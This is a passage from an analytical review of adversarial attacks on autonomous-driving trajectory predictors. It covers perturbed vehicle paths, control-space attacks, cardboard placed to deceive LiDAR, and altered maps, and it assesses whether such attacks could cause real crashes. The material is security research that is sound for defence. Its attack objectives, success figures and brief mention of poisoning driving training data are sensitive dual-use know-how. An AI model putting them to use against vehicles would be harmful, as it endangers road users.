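| Trajectron++ with lane map | – | – | 2.69 → 6.81 |

The increase in prediction error ranges from 27% for GRIP++ on NGSIM to more than 400% for Trajectron++ on Apolloscape. It is largest where the predictor was accurate before the attack, partly because the same number of added metres is a larger percentage of a small error. Trajectron++ was the most accurate predictor on Apolloscape and NGSIM before the attack, but FQA had the lowest error on both under attack.

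Zhang and colleagues attribute this to FQA's reliance on the last two observed positions, which makes changes to earlier positions ineffective. Reliance on the last positions seemed to be a weakness in the pedestrian predictors. The motion limits may explain the difference, because moving a car's last two points in opposite directions usually takes more acceleration than the limits allow.

They also credit the lane map with making Trajectron++ more robust. The map lowered the error under attack, but it lowered the ordinary error more, so the attack added 4.1 metres of error with the map and 3.4 without it.

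On Apolloscape, they varied the position limit and the length of the attack:

| White-box attack on Apolloscape | Rise in ADE / FDE | Average shift sideways / lengthwise | Shifts above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, 1 m limit | 239% / 206% | 2.49 m / 6.31 m | 53.6% |
| One forecast, 0.2 m limit | 86% / 80% | 1.31 m / 1.40 m | 27% |
| All forecasts for 3 seconds, 1 m limit | 142% / 127% | 0.95 m / 1.55 m | 22% |

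Even shifts of at most 20 centimetres in the driver's path nearly doubled the forecast error. The three-second attack matters most for driving, because a planner is more likely to act on a false forecast that persists. That attack moved the forecast sideways by only about a quarter of a lane on average, so the headline figures overstate the effect an attacker could sustain.

About 90% of the perturbations also increased the error when tried on another predictor, but usually by less. On average, the error on the new predictor was 61% to 65% of the error on the original one when the new predictor was FQA, 40% to 43% when it was GRIP++ and about 16% when it was Trajectron++.

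Some of these errors may not be real mistakes, because the forecast is based on the altered path but compared with what the car did after its original path. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left in the recording. If the altered path leaves the car moving too fast or too far to one side to make the turn, a forecast that it will go straight is correct but still counts as a large error.

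### Choosing the false forecast

In a targeted attack, the attacker decides in advance what the false forecast should be. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, minimise

L = Σₜ wₜ ‖Yₜ − Vₜ‖

where V is the path that the attacker wants the predictor to forecast. The weights w add up to 1 and increase over the horizon, because the place where the car seems to end up matters more than how it gets there. The limits are the same as in Zhang and colleagues' attack, but each point has its own θ, so one excessive shift no longer shrinks all the others.

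Tan and colleagues attacked GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on 100 scenes each from Apolloscape and nuScenes. Their chosen paths were on average 0.9 to 2.7 metres from the recorded ones. The attacks brought the forecasts within 0.03 to 0.28 metres of the chosen paths, but random noise left them 1.0 to 2.3 metres away. The attack can fail when the chosen path is extreme, for instance when it makes the car seem much faster than it is.

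The attack tolerates small steering errors, though a human driver would probably make larger ones. Tan and colleagues randomly moved each altered position by up to 2% of the distance between positions, which is about 10 centimetres for a car at 10 metres per second. The forecasts still came within 0.10 to 0.51 metres of the chosen path.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle. One path took 13 to 162 seconds on average to compute but covers only two or three seconds of driving. Using 10 rounds instead of 100 cut the time to between 4 and 39 seconds, and the forecasts were still within 0.4 metres of the chosen path. Tan and colleagues suggest that an attacker could compute paths beforehand and pick a suitable one on the road.

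A stored path would have to work in whatever traffic the attacker met. Removing all but one of the other road users in a test on 20 Apolloscape scenes increased the average gap between the forecast and the chosen path from 0.22 to 0.33 metres for GRIP++ and from 0.03 to 0.10 metres for Trajectron++. Other road users had some effect on the forecast, but the target agent's own past mattered far more, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests in empty traffic.

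### Attacks with gentler driving

*SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) first searches for the positions within 1 metre of the recorded ones that most damage the forecast, ignoring all limits on motion. It then simulates a car that follows these positions as closely as its steering allows.

The simulated car steers towards a point ahead of it on the path. The distance d to this point, in metres, is twice the average speed in metres per second. If the point lies a distance s to one side of the car's heading, the curvature the car needs is

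c = 2s / d²

At 10 metres per second, the car aims 20 metres ahead, and an offset of half a metre calls for a gentle curve with a radius of 400 metres. At 3 metres per second, the same offset gives a radius of 36 metres. The method is "speed-adaptive" because a slow car can follow sharper bends than a fast one. The method also limits how quickly the curvature changes, since a driver can't turn the wheel instantly. The altered path ends at the first recorded future position, so it joins the real future path smoothly.

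SA-Attack increased the ADE by 120% and the FDE by 82% on average for GRIP++ and Trajectron++. Accelerations in its paths never exceeded 1.8 metres per second squared, whereas about a tenth of the paths from Zhang and colleagues' method needed more than 6. SA-Attack was more effective than that method on Trajectron++ and about as effective on GRIP++, although Yin and colleagues ran the older attack for only 50 rounds, half the original number.

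So violent driving is not necessary to mislead these predictors. However, the method appears to space the positions on the rebuilt path evenly, as if the car kept a constant speed, which weakens the result. This spacing would help explain the low accelerations, but it could also remove any braking from the observed past. The predictor's input would then contain no braking on which to base a forecast of further braking.

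### DTP-Attack and yes-or-no feedback

DTP-Attack, which Li and colleagues published in March 2026, uses no gradients and no error scores. After each query, the search receives only a yes or a no, depending on whether the forecast has moved far enough. It works by walking along the boundary between the paths that fool the predictor and those that don't:

1. The attacker tries random changes to the recorded path until one succeeds. This change is usually much larger than necessary.
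2. The attacker takes a step at right angles to the direction back to the recorded path. The altered path changes but stays about as far from the recorded one.
3. The attacker takes a step towards the recorded path, which makes the change smaller.

If a step changes the answer to no, the attacker tries a shorter one. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the steps become tiny or the search reaches its limit. In one example, the size of the change fell from 9.48 to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007, about twice the 1,000-query budget of the main tests.

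The attacker needs access to more than yes-or-no answers. Li and colleagues get each answer by comparing the forecast coordinates with the recorded future path, so someone has to know both. An outsider might instead watch whether the ego vehicle brakes, but the study did not test this.

Li and colleagues count a faked manoeuvre as a success if it moves the forecast by more than 2 metres sideways or 3 metres lengthwise on average, and if the altered path also satisfies the vehicle model from SA-Attack. The success rate was 76% to 81% for GRIP++ and Trajectron++ without a map, and 41% for Trajectron++ with one. Li and colleagues do not report accelerations. The vehicle model limits how quickly a car can change its steering, so passing this check does not show that the speed changes were gentle.

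They describe the perturbations as smaller than 0.45 metres, but this figure is an average, not a limit on each point. It also comes from the attacks on forecast error, not from the faked manoeuvres. They call it a mean squared error, which should be in square metres. If it is a mean squared error, the typical shift is the square root of 0.45, or about 0.67 metres.

The attacks on forecast error multiplied the ADE by 1.9 to 4.2. These factors depend heavily on the researchers' thresholds, because the attack moves the altered path back towards the original until the forecast only just counts as wrong. On Apolloscape the threshold was 3.5 metres, and the average errors under attack were 4.2 and 4.7 metres. DTP-Attack did better than particle swarm optimisation, but the researchers limited the older method to changes no larger than DTP-Attack had needed.

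### Newer predictors

Most of these studies test GRIP++ and Trajectron++, and DTP-Attack tests only those two. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) attacked more recent predictors on rounD, a dataset of German roundabouts. Their attack altered acceleration and steering instead of moving positions directly. The table gives the ADE, in metres, of the best of six forecasts for predictors trained on rounD and attacked using their own gradients.

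| Predictor | No attack | 0.25 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 2.32 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.23 |

AutoBot and Wayformer look extremely vulnerable, but the results are suspicious. Quadrupling the limit had almost no effect, and paths computed against ADAPT damaged AutoBot's forecasts as much as those computed against AutoBot itself. The researchers could not directly attack FJMP, a joint predictor, but its error rose from 2.0 to about 12.6 metres on paths computed for the other three models.

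They conclude that an attacker doesn't need access to the predictor in the car. But a tuned attack should work best on the predictor it was tuned on, so something that all the altered paths share probably causes most of the damage to the forecasts. This may be the smoothing that the attack applies to every path, which could be tested by running the same processing with no perturbation.

In 2026, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues used a similar attack with a limit of 0.25 metres. On rounD, Trajectron++'s error rose from 0.12 to 4.99 metres, while ADAPT's rose only from 0.54 to 0.66. On left turns from a driving simulator, ADAPT's error rose more, from 1.17 to 1.87 metres, while Trajectron++'s rose from 0.47 to 0.66. ADAPT's apparent robustness may therefore depend on the kind of traffic.

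### Attacks on maps and other inputs

Some attacks mislead the forecast without anyone driving unusually. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume the attacker can change the numbers that describe the scene inside the car's software. Their networks forecast the ego vehicle's own path, and the final error reached about 8 metres on live data from a test car. The attack in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) poisons a driving system's training data so that the system misbehaves when several vehicles later drive in a set pattern.

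Zheng and colleagues altered the map that the self-driving car downloads, changing a few pixels in maps stored as images and shifting lane points in maps stored as coordinates. On nuScenes, this increased the errors of four predictors, including Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, by 29% to 110%. The attack did not change any road user's observed path, so these errors show how much the predictors rely on the road layout but not how they respond to other drivers.

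## Could a real vehicle drive the altered path, and what changes if it must?

A real vehicle could drive some of the altered paths, but the paths that cause the largest errors are often physically impossible. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) tested this on left turns in a driving simulator. The average forecast error rose from 0.12 to 4.05 metres when the attacker could move the observed positions freely, but only to 1.03 metres when the attacker could change only acceleration and steering. When the car also had to stay close to its recorded turn afterwards, the error was 0.25 metres. Limiting how far each position moves does not ensure that a path is drivable, because acceleration also depends on the time between positions.

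### A five-centimetre zigzag

The following calculation does not come from any of the studies. Suppose a car drives straight ahead at constant speed, and an attacker shifts its observed positions by a distance s, alternately to the left and to the right. If Δt is the time between positions, the sideways acceleration at the middle one of any three positions is

a = (s + 2s + s) / Δt² = 4s / Δt²

With s = 5 centimetres and ten positions per second, the car needs an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what it can reach in emergency braking. With two positions per second, it needs only 0.8, which a gentle turn of the wheel can produce. So a perturbation that is impossible to drive in one dataset can be easy in another with a lower sampling rate.

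The table applies the formula to three of the attacks. The last column assumes the attacker uses the full distance limit and ignores any other limits.

| Attack | Positions per second | Acceleration for a 5 cm zigzag | Distance limit | Acceleration for a zigzag at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, left turns | 10 | 20 m/s² | 0.9 m | 360 m/s² |
| Saadatnejad and colleagues, pedestrians | 2.5 | 1.25 m/s² | 0.2 m | 5 m/s² |
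| Zhang and colleagues, Apolloscape | 2 | 0.8 m/s² | 1 m | 16 m/s² |

People could probably walk many of S-ATTack's altered paths. Its average shift against directional pooling was 4.2 centimetres, and a zigzag of that size requires an acceleration of about 1 metre per second squared. In the social force model, a person who starts walking from a standstill accelerates at up to 2.7 metres per second squared. But S-ATTack's shifts are uneven and largest at the end, so some of its paths contain much sharper changes than a 4.2-centimetre zigzag.

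The formula gives an average acceleration around the middle position. A car following a long zigzag would need at least twice that acceleration at its peaks. So when positions are half a second apart, a path can look barely possible but be impossible to drive between them.

### Changing the controls instead of the positions

*AdvDO* deals with both problems by altering how the car drives and then working out where it would end up. The researchers describe the car by its position (x, y), heading θ and speed v. The driver has two controls, the acceleration a and the curvature κ, which is one divided by the radius of the turn. A simple vehicle model gives the state one time step later:

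v′ = v + aΔt

θ′ = θ + vκΔt

x′ = x + v cos θ Δt

y′ = y + v sin θ Δt

The same equations can also be solved in reverse to get the acceleration from two successive speeds, and the curvature from the change in heading divided by the distance travelled.

nuScenes has two positions per second, and controls calculated directly from them are unreliable. AdvDO therefore first fills in the path between positions with straight lines and calculates the controls from that. It then adjusts the controls until the simulated car passes close to the recorded positions while keeping its acceleration and steering within the limits of a real vehicle.

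The attacker then perturbs these controls by projected gradient descent. Every step in the vehicle model is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a little more acceleration or steering at any moment would change the forecast. Written as a quantity to minimise, the objective is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ ‖Yₜ − Zₜ‖ + αC + βB + γP

The first term rewards a large forecast error. C penalises the altered path for coming close to other road users, an explicit penalty that the predictors under attack lack. B penalises straying from the original path, with a tolerance of 1 metre, and P penalises exceeding the physical limits. The researchers set α to 0.3 and β to 0.1 and ran 30 rounds.

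Shifts in position build up gradually under this method. A car that accelerates by an extra 1 metre per second squared for one second ends up half a metre further along and 1 metre per second faster. The attacker would have to reverse the controls at every step to produce a zigzag, and the limits on the controls keep it small.

### AdvDO's results on nuScenes

The researchers attacked AgentFormer and Trajectron++, each with and without a lane map, on 150 nuScenes scenes. They compared two versions of AdvDO. One keeps the car's recorded state at the start of the observed path, and the other keeps its recorded state at the end, when the forecast is made. They also ran Zhang and colleagues' attack twice, once with its original limits on motion and once with corrected ones.

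The table gives the average displacement error in metres.

| Predictor | No attack | Zhang and colleagues, original limits | Zhang and colleagues, corrected limits | AdvDO, end fixed | AdvDO, start fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
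| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

The corrected limits made Zhang and colleagues' attack almost harmless. The original limits came from dataset statistics and restricted how quickly the heading could change, while the corrected ones came from real vehicles and restricted the curvature of the path. The difference matters most at low speed. A car turning at half a radian per second follows a curve with a radius of 20 metres if it is moving at 10 metres per second. At 1 metre per second, the radius would be 2 metres, tighter than an ordinary car can turn.

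With the original limits, only 9% to 14% of the altered paths broke the curvature limit, yet correcting the limits removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Either a few impossible paths caused most of the added error, or the corrected limits also restricted many paths that met the curvature limit, but the researchers do not report which.

Drivable paths can still be harmful. AdvDO's paths met the curvature limit in every case and still raised the error by 70% to 85% with the start fixed. The older attack first finds a damaging perturbation, then shrinks the whole perturbation until the path meets the limits. AdvDO searches only among drivable paths from the beginning, so strict limits weaken it much less.

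Fixing the end of the path removed more than half of AdvDO's effect, leaving an error increase of 15% to 32%. This fits *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars* (2024), which found that Trajectron++ and AgentFormer are sensitive almost only to the most recent position and velocity. The remaining increase is also easier to interpret, because a car whose last observed position, heading and speed match the recording can still follow the recorded future. The increase therefore can't result from that future having become impossible, though the altered past may still make a different one more likely.

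The altered paths also looked fairly ordinary. Five licensed drivers viewed 50 of them on a map and, on average, judged only 2.2 to break traffic rules. The test had few judges, and it checked driving behaviour rather than whether a vehicle could physically follow the paths.

The attack mostly distorted the forecast for the attacking car itself. Under attack, the average error for the other road users was 2.03 metres with AgentFormer and 1.98 with Trajectron++, close to the predictors' ordinary errors. An attacker who drives realistically can therefore easily distort the forecast for their own car, but has much less influence through the interaction module. In simulation, the false forecasts still made some planners crash or leave the road.

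### A future the car can no longer reach

Even if a vehicle could drive the altered past, it may not be able to follow the recorded future from there. An example with invented numbers shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose an attacker adds 1 metre per second squared to a car's acceleration throughout an observed period of 1.1 seconds. At the end, the car is 0.6 metres ahead of its recorded position and moving 1.1 metres per second faster than recorded. If the driver then makes exactly the recorded pedal and steering movements for the next 1.2 seconds, the car ends up 1.9 metres beyond its recorded position, with an average gap of 1.3 metres over those 1.2 seconds.

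A predictor that forecast this new path perfectly would therefore have an average displacement error of 1.3 metres. No forecast that the car could follow would have a low error, because the first recorded future position is only a tenth of a second away and the car can't drop back by more than half a metre in that time.

Yin and colleagues' altered paths rejoin the recording at its first future position, but a car that arrives there at a different speed may be unable to follow the rest of the recorded path. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues instead alter the past and the future together. They calculate the acceleration and curvature for the whole recording, perturb both, and simulate the whole drive. The altered future must stay close to the recorded path, so a car that turned left in the recording still turns left after the attack.

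The controls may differ from their recorded values by at most 2 metres per second squared for acceleration and 0.05 per metre for curvature. The resulting acceleration must also stay within the dataset's range, and the resulting curvature must not exceed 0.2 per metre, which gives a minimum turning radius of 5 metres.

Limits on the controls do not keep the car near its original path, because small changes add up. The researchers therefore add a penalty for each position:

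penalty = −ln(0.9 − d)

Here d is the distance in metres from the original path. As d approaches 0.9, the penalty grows without limit, and the attacker keeps halving any step that would cross this boundary until it no longer does. For observed positions, d is the distance from where the car was at the same moment. In a variant, d is the distance from the car's recorded line of travel, except at the last position. For future positions, d is always the distance from the line, so the car may run early or late as long as it makes the same turn.

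### Left turns in a driving simulator

In the 1,024 simulated left turns, the drivers went either before or after the oncoming self-driving car, which kept a constant speed. Trajectron++ received 12 positions, a tenth of a second apart, and forecast the next 12.

A predictor trained only on left turns might fail on anything else, so the researchers trained Trajectron++ on these recordings and nuScenes together. They also smoothed the recorded positions, because measurement noise alone would have implied large accelerations, as in the zigzag calculation.

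The table shows the results when the attacker tried to maximise the average displacement error. The largest shift and the acceleration are averages over all scenes. The collision rate compares the turning car's forecasts with the oncoming car's recorded path.

| What the attacker may change | ADE | Largest shift of an observed position | Acceleration (m/s²) | Predicted collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
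| Nothing | 0.115 m | – | 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Positions | 4.045 m | 0.77 m | 53.4 | 0.7% |
| Positions, within Zhang and colleagues' limits | 3.073 m | 0.71 m | 49.4 | 0.7% |
| Controls | 1.030 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 | 1.4% |
| Controls, with the future constrained | 0.250 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 | 2.1% |

When the attacker moved positions directly, the average acceleration was above 30 metres per second squared for every aim tested, which is more than any car can reach. Zhang and colleagues' limits barely helped, because some of the simulated drives in the dataset end in collisions, and their extreme accelerations widen any limits based on it.

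The altered positions also implied an average turning radius of less than 5 centimetres. That figure probably exaggerates the problem, because curvature is the change in heading divided by the distance travelled, so a small sideways shift produces an enormous curvature when a car is barely moving. The accelerations alone show that these paths are impossible.

Trajectron++ may have failed on these inputs mainly because they were unlike anything in its training data. Schumann and colleagues point out that a simple filter on acceleration would detect them. The error of 4.045 metres is therefore weak evidence of how the predictor would perform against a driver who tried to mislead it.

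The attack on the controls raised the error ninefold with accelerations that any car can manage. But the altered paths moved by almost the full 0.9 metres allowed, more than in the example with invented numbers. Trajectron++ could have predicted the altered car's motion correctly and still scored an error of about 1 metre, so we can't tell from this result how much of the error came from bad predictions.

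Constraining the future lowers the error to 0.250 metres, still more than twice the ordinary error. This is the most meaningful of the attacks on ADE, but it did not find the largest average error possible under these constraints. An attack on the final displacement error under the same constraints produced an average error of 0.581 metres and a largest shift of 0.46 metres. A better search might find more damaging paths that are just as drivable.

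The scoring also leaves some uncertainty, because the researchers generate an altered future but still calculate the errors from the recorded one. With shifts of 15 centimetres, the two are probably close, though the constraint lets the car run ahead or fall behind. Comparing each forecast with the altered future would be a cleaner test, because the simulated car follows that path.

### A second predictor and real roundabouts

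Schumann et al. extended the study to two predictors and several datasets and again found higher errors and collision rates under attack. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues applied the same kind of attack to Trajectron++ and ADAPT in 2026, and their figures are the most useful for comparing predictors. They used the left turns and the real roundabouts of rounD, where the target agent tries to enter in front of the ego vehicle.

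With a limit of 1 metre on left turns, the attack raised Trajectron++'s error from 0.47 to 2.06 metres and ADAPT's from 1.17 to 2.95. These figures are not comparable with the 2025 results, because Trajectron++'s error before the attack was already four times as high as it was there. But they show that a drivable attack can have a larger effect than the increase to 0.250 metres suggests.

The roundabout results differ far more between predictors. With the 1-metre limit, the attack raised Trajectron++'s error from 0.12 to 6.34 metres, but ADAPT's only from 0.54 to 0.75. Trajectron++'s error already reached 4.99 metres with a limit of 0.25 metres.

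Comparing the two models helps to separate mistakes from correct responses to a changed past. If a drivable change of 25 centimetres really implied a future 5 metres away, the attack on ADAPT could have used the same change, and a correct forecast would have moved by 5 metres. The attack produced no shift close to that size, so either Trajectron++ overreacts to small changes or ADAPT fails to respond to important ones. Overreaction seems more likely, because randomized smoothing, which averages forecasts over noisy copies of the input, removed most of Trajectron++'s added error.

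As with AutoBot and Wayformer in *STEP*, the processing of the altered paths may have caused some of the damage, so a run without perturbation would be a useful control here too.

### Forecasting a crash that will not happen

Large errors do not lead to predicted collisions on the left turns. Even the false positive collision attack of Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, which is designed to cause them, raised the rate only from 1.5% to about 2%. It minimises

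L = (1/K) Σₖ minₜ ‖Ỹₖₜ − Eₜ‖

Here Ỹₖₜ is the turning car's position at step t in the k-th forecast, Eₜ is the oncoming car's recorded position, and K is 100. Under Zhang and colleagues' limits on motion, the predicted collision rate did not rise.

In the left-turn results, the attack that moved positions freely multiplied the forecast error by 35 but halved the predicted collision rate. Constraining the future produced the smallest errors and the highest collision rate. This fits the researchers' explanation that a forecast can miss the oncoming car by swinging wide, because a small error doesn't move the forecast far enough to miss the car.

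Part of the reason may be that the left-turn attack's objective averages the closest approach over all 100 forecasts, so an attacker can lower it by bringing every forecast slightly closer without causing any overlap. S-ATTack worked much better once it concentrated on a single meeting, and the left-turn attack could similarly focus on the few forecasts that already pass close to the oncoming car. Its objective also uses the distance between the cars' recorded points, while the collision rate counts overlaps between their outlines.

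S-ATTack's collision rates of 59% to 90% for pedestrians therefore can't be assumed to hold for cars that must drive realistically. But the low rate on left turns is poor evidence that Trajectron++ has learned avoidance, because the geometry of the turn could keep the rate low even if the model ignored the oncoming car. To test this, a researcher could hide the oncoming car from the predictor and repeat the attack. If the collision rate stayed near 2%, learned avoidance would explain little of the low rate.

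### Hiding a crash that will happen

The false negative collision attack, which hides a real collision course, looks much more successful. By changing only the controls, Schumann and colleagues produced such a course in 72.3% of scenes. The observed path moved by at most 5 to 7 centimetres on average, and only 1.8% of the forecasts overlapped the oncoming car's path.

The change to the past seems to contribute very little. When the attacker could move positions freely, the largest shift was 42 to 47 centimetres, but the success rate was almost the same, at about 74%. For the attack on the controls, the forecast error against the recorded future was 0.11 to 0.12 metres, the same as without an attack. Trajectron++ received almost the original past and made almost the original forecast, but the car then moved differently from that forecast.

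An attacking car can cause a collision without a misleading past trajectory. Changing its acceleration by 2 metres per second squared for 1.2 seconds moves it 1.4 metres from where it would have been, and steering can move it further. On a turn across oncoming traffic, that is often enough. The researchers do not report a control in which the attacker changes only its future path. If that control also succeeded about 70% of the time, the attack would be very weak evidence about this predictor in particular.

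Could any predictor do better? Let X and X̃ be two nearly identical pasts, followed by different futures Z and Z̃. For a predictor f that outputs a single path, the triangle inequality gives

‖f(X) − Z‖ + ‖f(X̃) − Z̃‖ ≥ ‖Z − Z̃‖ − ‖f(X) − f(X̃)‖

The left side is the sum of the two forecast errors. Suppose the futures end 1.4 metres apart and the two forecasts end 0.1 metres apart. The final errors must then add up to at least 1.3 metres, however good the predictor is. It could get both futures right only if its forecast moved by 1.4 metres in response to a 5-centimetre change in the past path. Attacks on displacement error treat that sensitivity as a defect. Five centimetres is also smaller than many errors in measuring a road user's position, so such a predictor would often be reacting to noise.

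A predictor that outputs many paths can also include the collision among them. The collision's probability should equal the share of drivers with this past who then turn into the oncoming car. That share is very small in ordinary traffic, so a forecast with 1.8% collisions might even overstate the risk. To show that the predictor is at fault, a test would have to compare the predicted probabilities with how often collisions follow similar pasts, rather than count how often an attacker can make the unlikely collision happen.

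The result does identify a real danger for the ego vehicle. The next forecasts would begin to reflect the turning car's new path, but 0.3 seconds after its acceleration changes by 2 metres per second squared, the car is only 9 centimetres from its expected position. The researchers chose the last moment at which the oncoming car could stop, so after even a short delay it can no longer stop in time. More information about the turning car, such as the angle of its front wheels, might reveal the change earlier. Otherwise, the planner would have to leave room for unlikely behaviour by the other driver.

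The false negative attack is a misleading test of social awareness because a socially aware predictor may do worse on it. A predictor that has learned that drivers avoid each other will, with good reason, give a low probability to a turn into an oncoming car, but an attacker who is willing to crash can make that turn. A predictor that ignores other road users might forecast the collision more often.

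## Do attacks found in simulation carry over to real traffic?

Attackers have produced false forecasts from a real car's sensor data, but the evidence that false forecasts cause crashes comes from simulators. That evidence is also weaker than the forecast errors suggest. *AdvDO* tested planners on a simulated car that was under attack and made a new plan every half second. The car collided in 12 of 150 scenes when it used one planner and in 7 when it used another, and the other vehicles in those scenes could not brake.

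### From a wrong forecast to a crash

An attacker who wants to cause a crash by driving a misleading path depends on a chain of events:

1. The attacker foresees the surrounding traffic, computes the path and drives it precisely.
2. The ego vehicle's perception reports the path without smoothing the perturbation away.
3. The forecast stays wrong over many updates.
4. The planner acts on the forecast.
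5. The other road users fail to compensate.

Let pₖ be the probability that step k happens, given that the earlier steps have happened. Then

P(crash) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each step had an 80% chance of succeeding, about a third of attacks would end in a crash, compared with about 3% if each had a 50% chance. Most attack studies assume the first two steps succeed and end their tests before the planner. Researchers have tested parts of every step, but with different cars, predictors and attacks, so multiplying their results would not give a meaningful probability.

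### Driving the computed path

On a real road, the attacker has to compute its path before the surrounding traffic moves. When Zhang and colleagues made the attacker forecast the next three seconds of traffic, the attack kept 95% of its effect.

Having to predict the traffic therefore seems to be a small obstacle for an attacker. But the other road users in this test kept to their recorded paths whatever the attacker did. In real traffic, a driver beside a car that drifts by up to a metre may slow down or move over, which would change the scene the attacker computed the path for.

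There is less evidence that anyone could drive the path precisely enough for the attack to work. Zhang and colleagues did not drive any of the paths they computed. Tan and colleagues found that their attack still worked after small random errors in each position, but a real car's errors can persist from one position to the next. A car that responds late to the steering runs wide for several positions in a row, which changes the shape of the path more than random scatter does.

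### What perception reports

Before the predictor receives a path, a detector finds the vehicle in each sensor reading and a tracker connects the detections over time. Trackers usually smooth out measurement noise, and this smoothing can also remove part of an attack, depending on the attack's shape. If a tracker averages each position with the ones before and after it, a zigzag of 15 centimetres to either side shrinks to 5 centimetres, while a slow drift to one side passes through almost unchanged. Smoothing should therefore weaken attacks that move positions abruptly more than attacks that change a car's acceleration and steering.

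In the attacks on nuScenes and Apolloscape recordings, the researchers alter the positions after detection and tracking, so they don't test whether a detector and tracker would reproduce the altered path. A fairer test would be to drive the altered path in front of a real sensor, or at least to simulate the sensor readings and run the detector and tracker on them.

### A parked car that appears to pull out

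*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* includes tests with real sensors. Instead of driving, the attacker places pieces of cardboard near a parked car, which add points to the ego vehicle's laser scan. The detector then misplaces the parked car, usually by less than a metre, and sometimes gets its heading wrong by almost 180 degrees. In nuScenes, where positions are half a second apart, a one-metre shift in the last position makes a parked car appear to move at 2 metres per second.

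The researchers concentrated the attack on a single "attack point" less than ten metres from the parked car. They chose this approach after altering the five observed positions one at a time and measuring the average distance between the parked car's forecast and the ego vehicle's planned path. Altering the last position cut this distance from 6.3 to 2.7 metres for Trajectron++ and to 3.9 metres for AgentFormer. Altering any of the first three positions left AgentFormer's distance at 5.8 metres or more. A fixed attack point also makes the ego vehicle's speed less important, because the laser scan from that point is much the same at any speed.

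For the physical test, the researchers put two A3 sheets of cardboard on tripods around a parked Tesla and drove a test car past it at 5 or 10 kilometres per hour. They counted a trial as successful if the attack moved the test car's planned path by more than a metre on average.

| Placement of the cardboards and the test car | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Computed placement | 18 of 20 |
| Random placement | 0 of 10 |
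| Cardboards 0.1 m from the computed place | 3 of 5 |
| Cardboards 0.3 m from the computed place | 1 of 5 |
| Cardboards rotated by up to 30 degrees | 5 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m further left | 2 of 5 |
| Test car 1 m further right | 3 of 5 |

These trials show that real objects can cause a false forecast through a real laser scanner, detector and tracker. The attack is fairly sensitive to the car's position, and fails about half the time when the car passes one metre to the side. The attacker needed no access to the car's live data, but did need full knowledge of its detector, tracker and predictor to compute the attack.

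The trials do not show how a car would behave in traffic. The researchers recorded sensor data during each drive and ran the driving software on it afterwards, so the test car never braked in response to the false forecast. At 10 kilometres per hour, a sudden stop would also have been fairly harmless.

The collision rate of up to 63% on nuScenes has a similar limitation. It counts forecasts for the parked car that cross the ego vehicle's original planned path, before the planner has responded. In a separate count of 400 planned paths, more than half changed enough to count as a sudden brake, a sudden acceleration or a lane change. Cardboard positions computed for Trajectron++ produced a collision rate of at most 31% when tried on a car that used AgentFormer.

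The result is also weak evidence about social awareness. The predictor received false positions that made the parked car appear to be moving, so forecasting that the car would pull out was partly a reasonable response.

### False inputs on live data

Mohan and colleagues tested attacks on live data from an Audi Q8 at three crossings. Three networks predicted the car's own next 20 positions from 97 numbers that described its motion, the lane and the ten nearest road users. An attack program inside the software changed each number by up to 0.05. The error at the last predicted position rose from less than 9 centimetres to between 5.3 and 8.0 metres. The predictions did not control the car.

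This is an open-loop test on real data, with real measurement errors and timing. It skips the first two steps in the chain, because nobody drove a misleading path and the attack changed the data after perception had produced it.

The limit of 0.05 is also less strict than it looks, because it applies to every number regardless of its unit. For a distance in metres, it allows a change of 5 centimetres. But if lane curvature is in the usual unit of one per metre, a change of 0.05 turns a straight lane into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. A car that follows this bend at 10 metres per second for two seconds ends up almost 10 metres from where a straight lane would have taken it. A prediction that is off by 8 metres could therefore be a reasonable response to a false lane. The researchers plan to attack the groups of inputs separately, which would show whether the false lane causes the error.

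### How long the forecast stays wrong

It is hard to keep a forecast wrong from one update to the next. Zhang and colleagues' attack shifted the forecast sideways less than half as far when it had to distort every update for three seconds.

The cardboard attack's effect also fades once the car passes the attack point, because the false position is no longer the latest one and the predictor gives it less weight. The researchers acknowledge a car that brakes suddenly at the attack point may drive normally again a moment later.

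A brief forecast error can still matter if the planner reacts strongly. Braking at 6 metres per second squared for half a second reduces a car's speed by 11 kilometres per hour, which may surprise the driver behind. A false forecast that makes the car drift towards another lane would probably have to last longer to cause a crash.

### The faked lane change on Baidu Apollo

Zhang and colleagues' false lane change is the case in which a complete driving program acted on a false forecast. For the original scene, Baidu Apollo's planning code calculated braking of 12 metres per second squared, which is more than Apollo's settings allow in normal driving. No car in the test braked that hard.

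The researchers also built a similar scene in LGSVL, a driving simulator, and ran Apollo 6.0 in it. Apollo used its own predictor, a neural network that takes two seconds of past movement as input, sampled ten times per second. The target agent's altered path again caused the predictor to falsely predict a lane change, and the simulated ego vehicle braked.

This reproduction is stronger evidence than the calculation, because the attack worked on a different predictor and the planner responded to it. It shows that Apollo can act on a false forecast, but a single example can't show how often that would happen. The researchers also do not report how many attempts they made, how hard the car braked or what would have happened to a car behind it.

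### Planner tests with and without replanning

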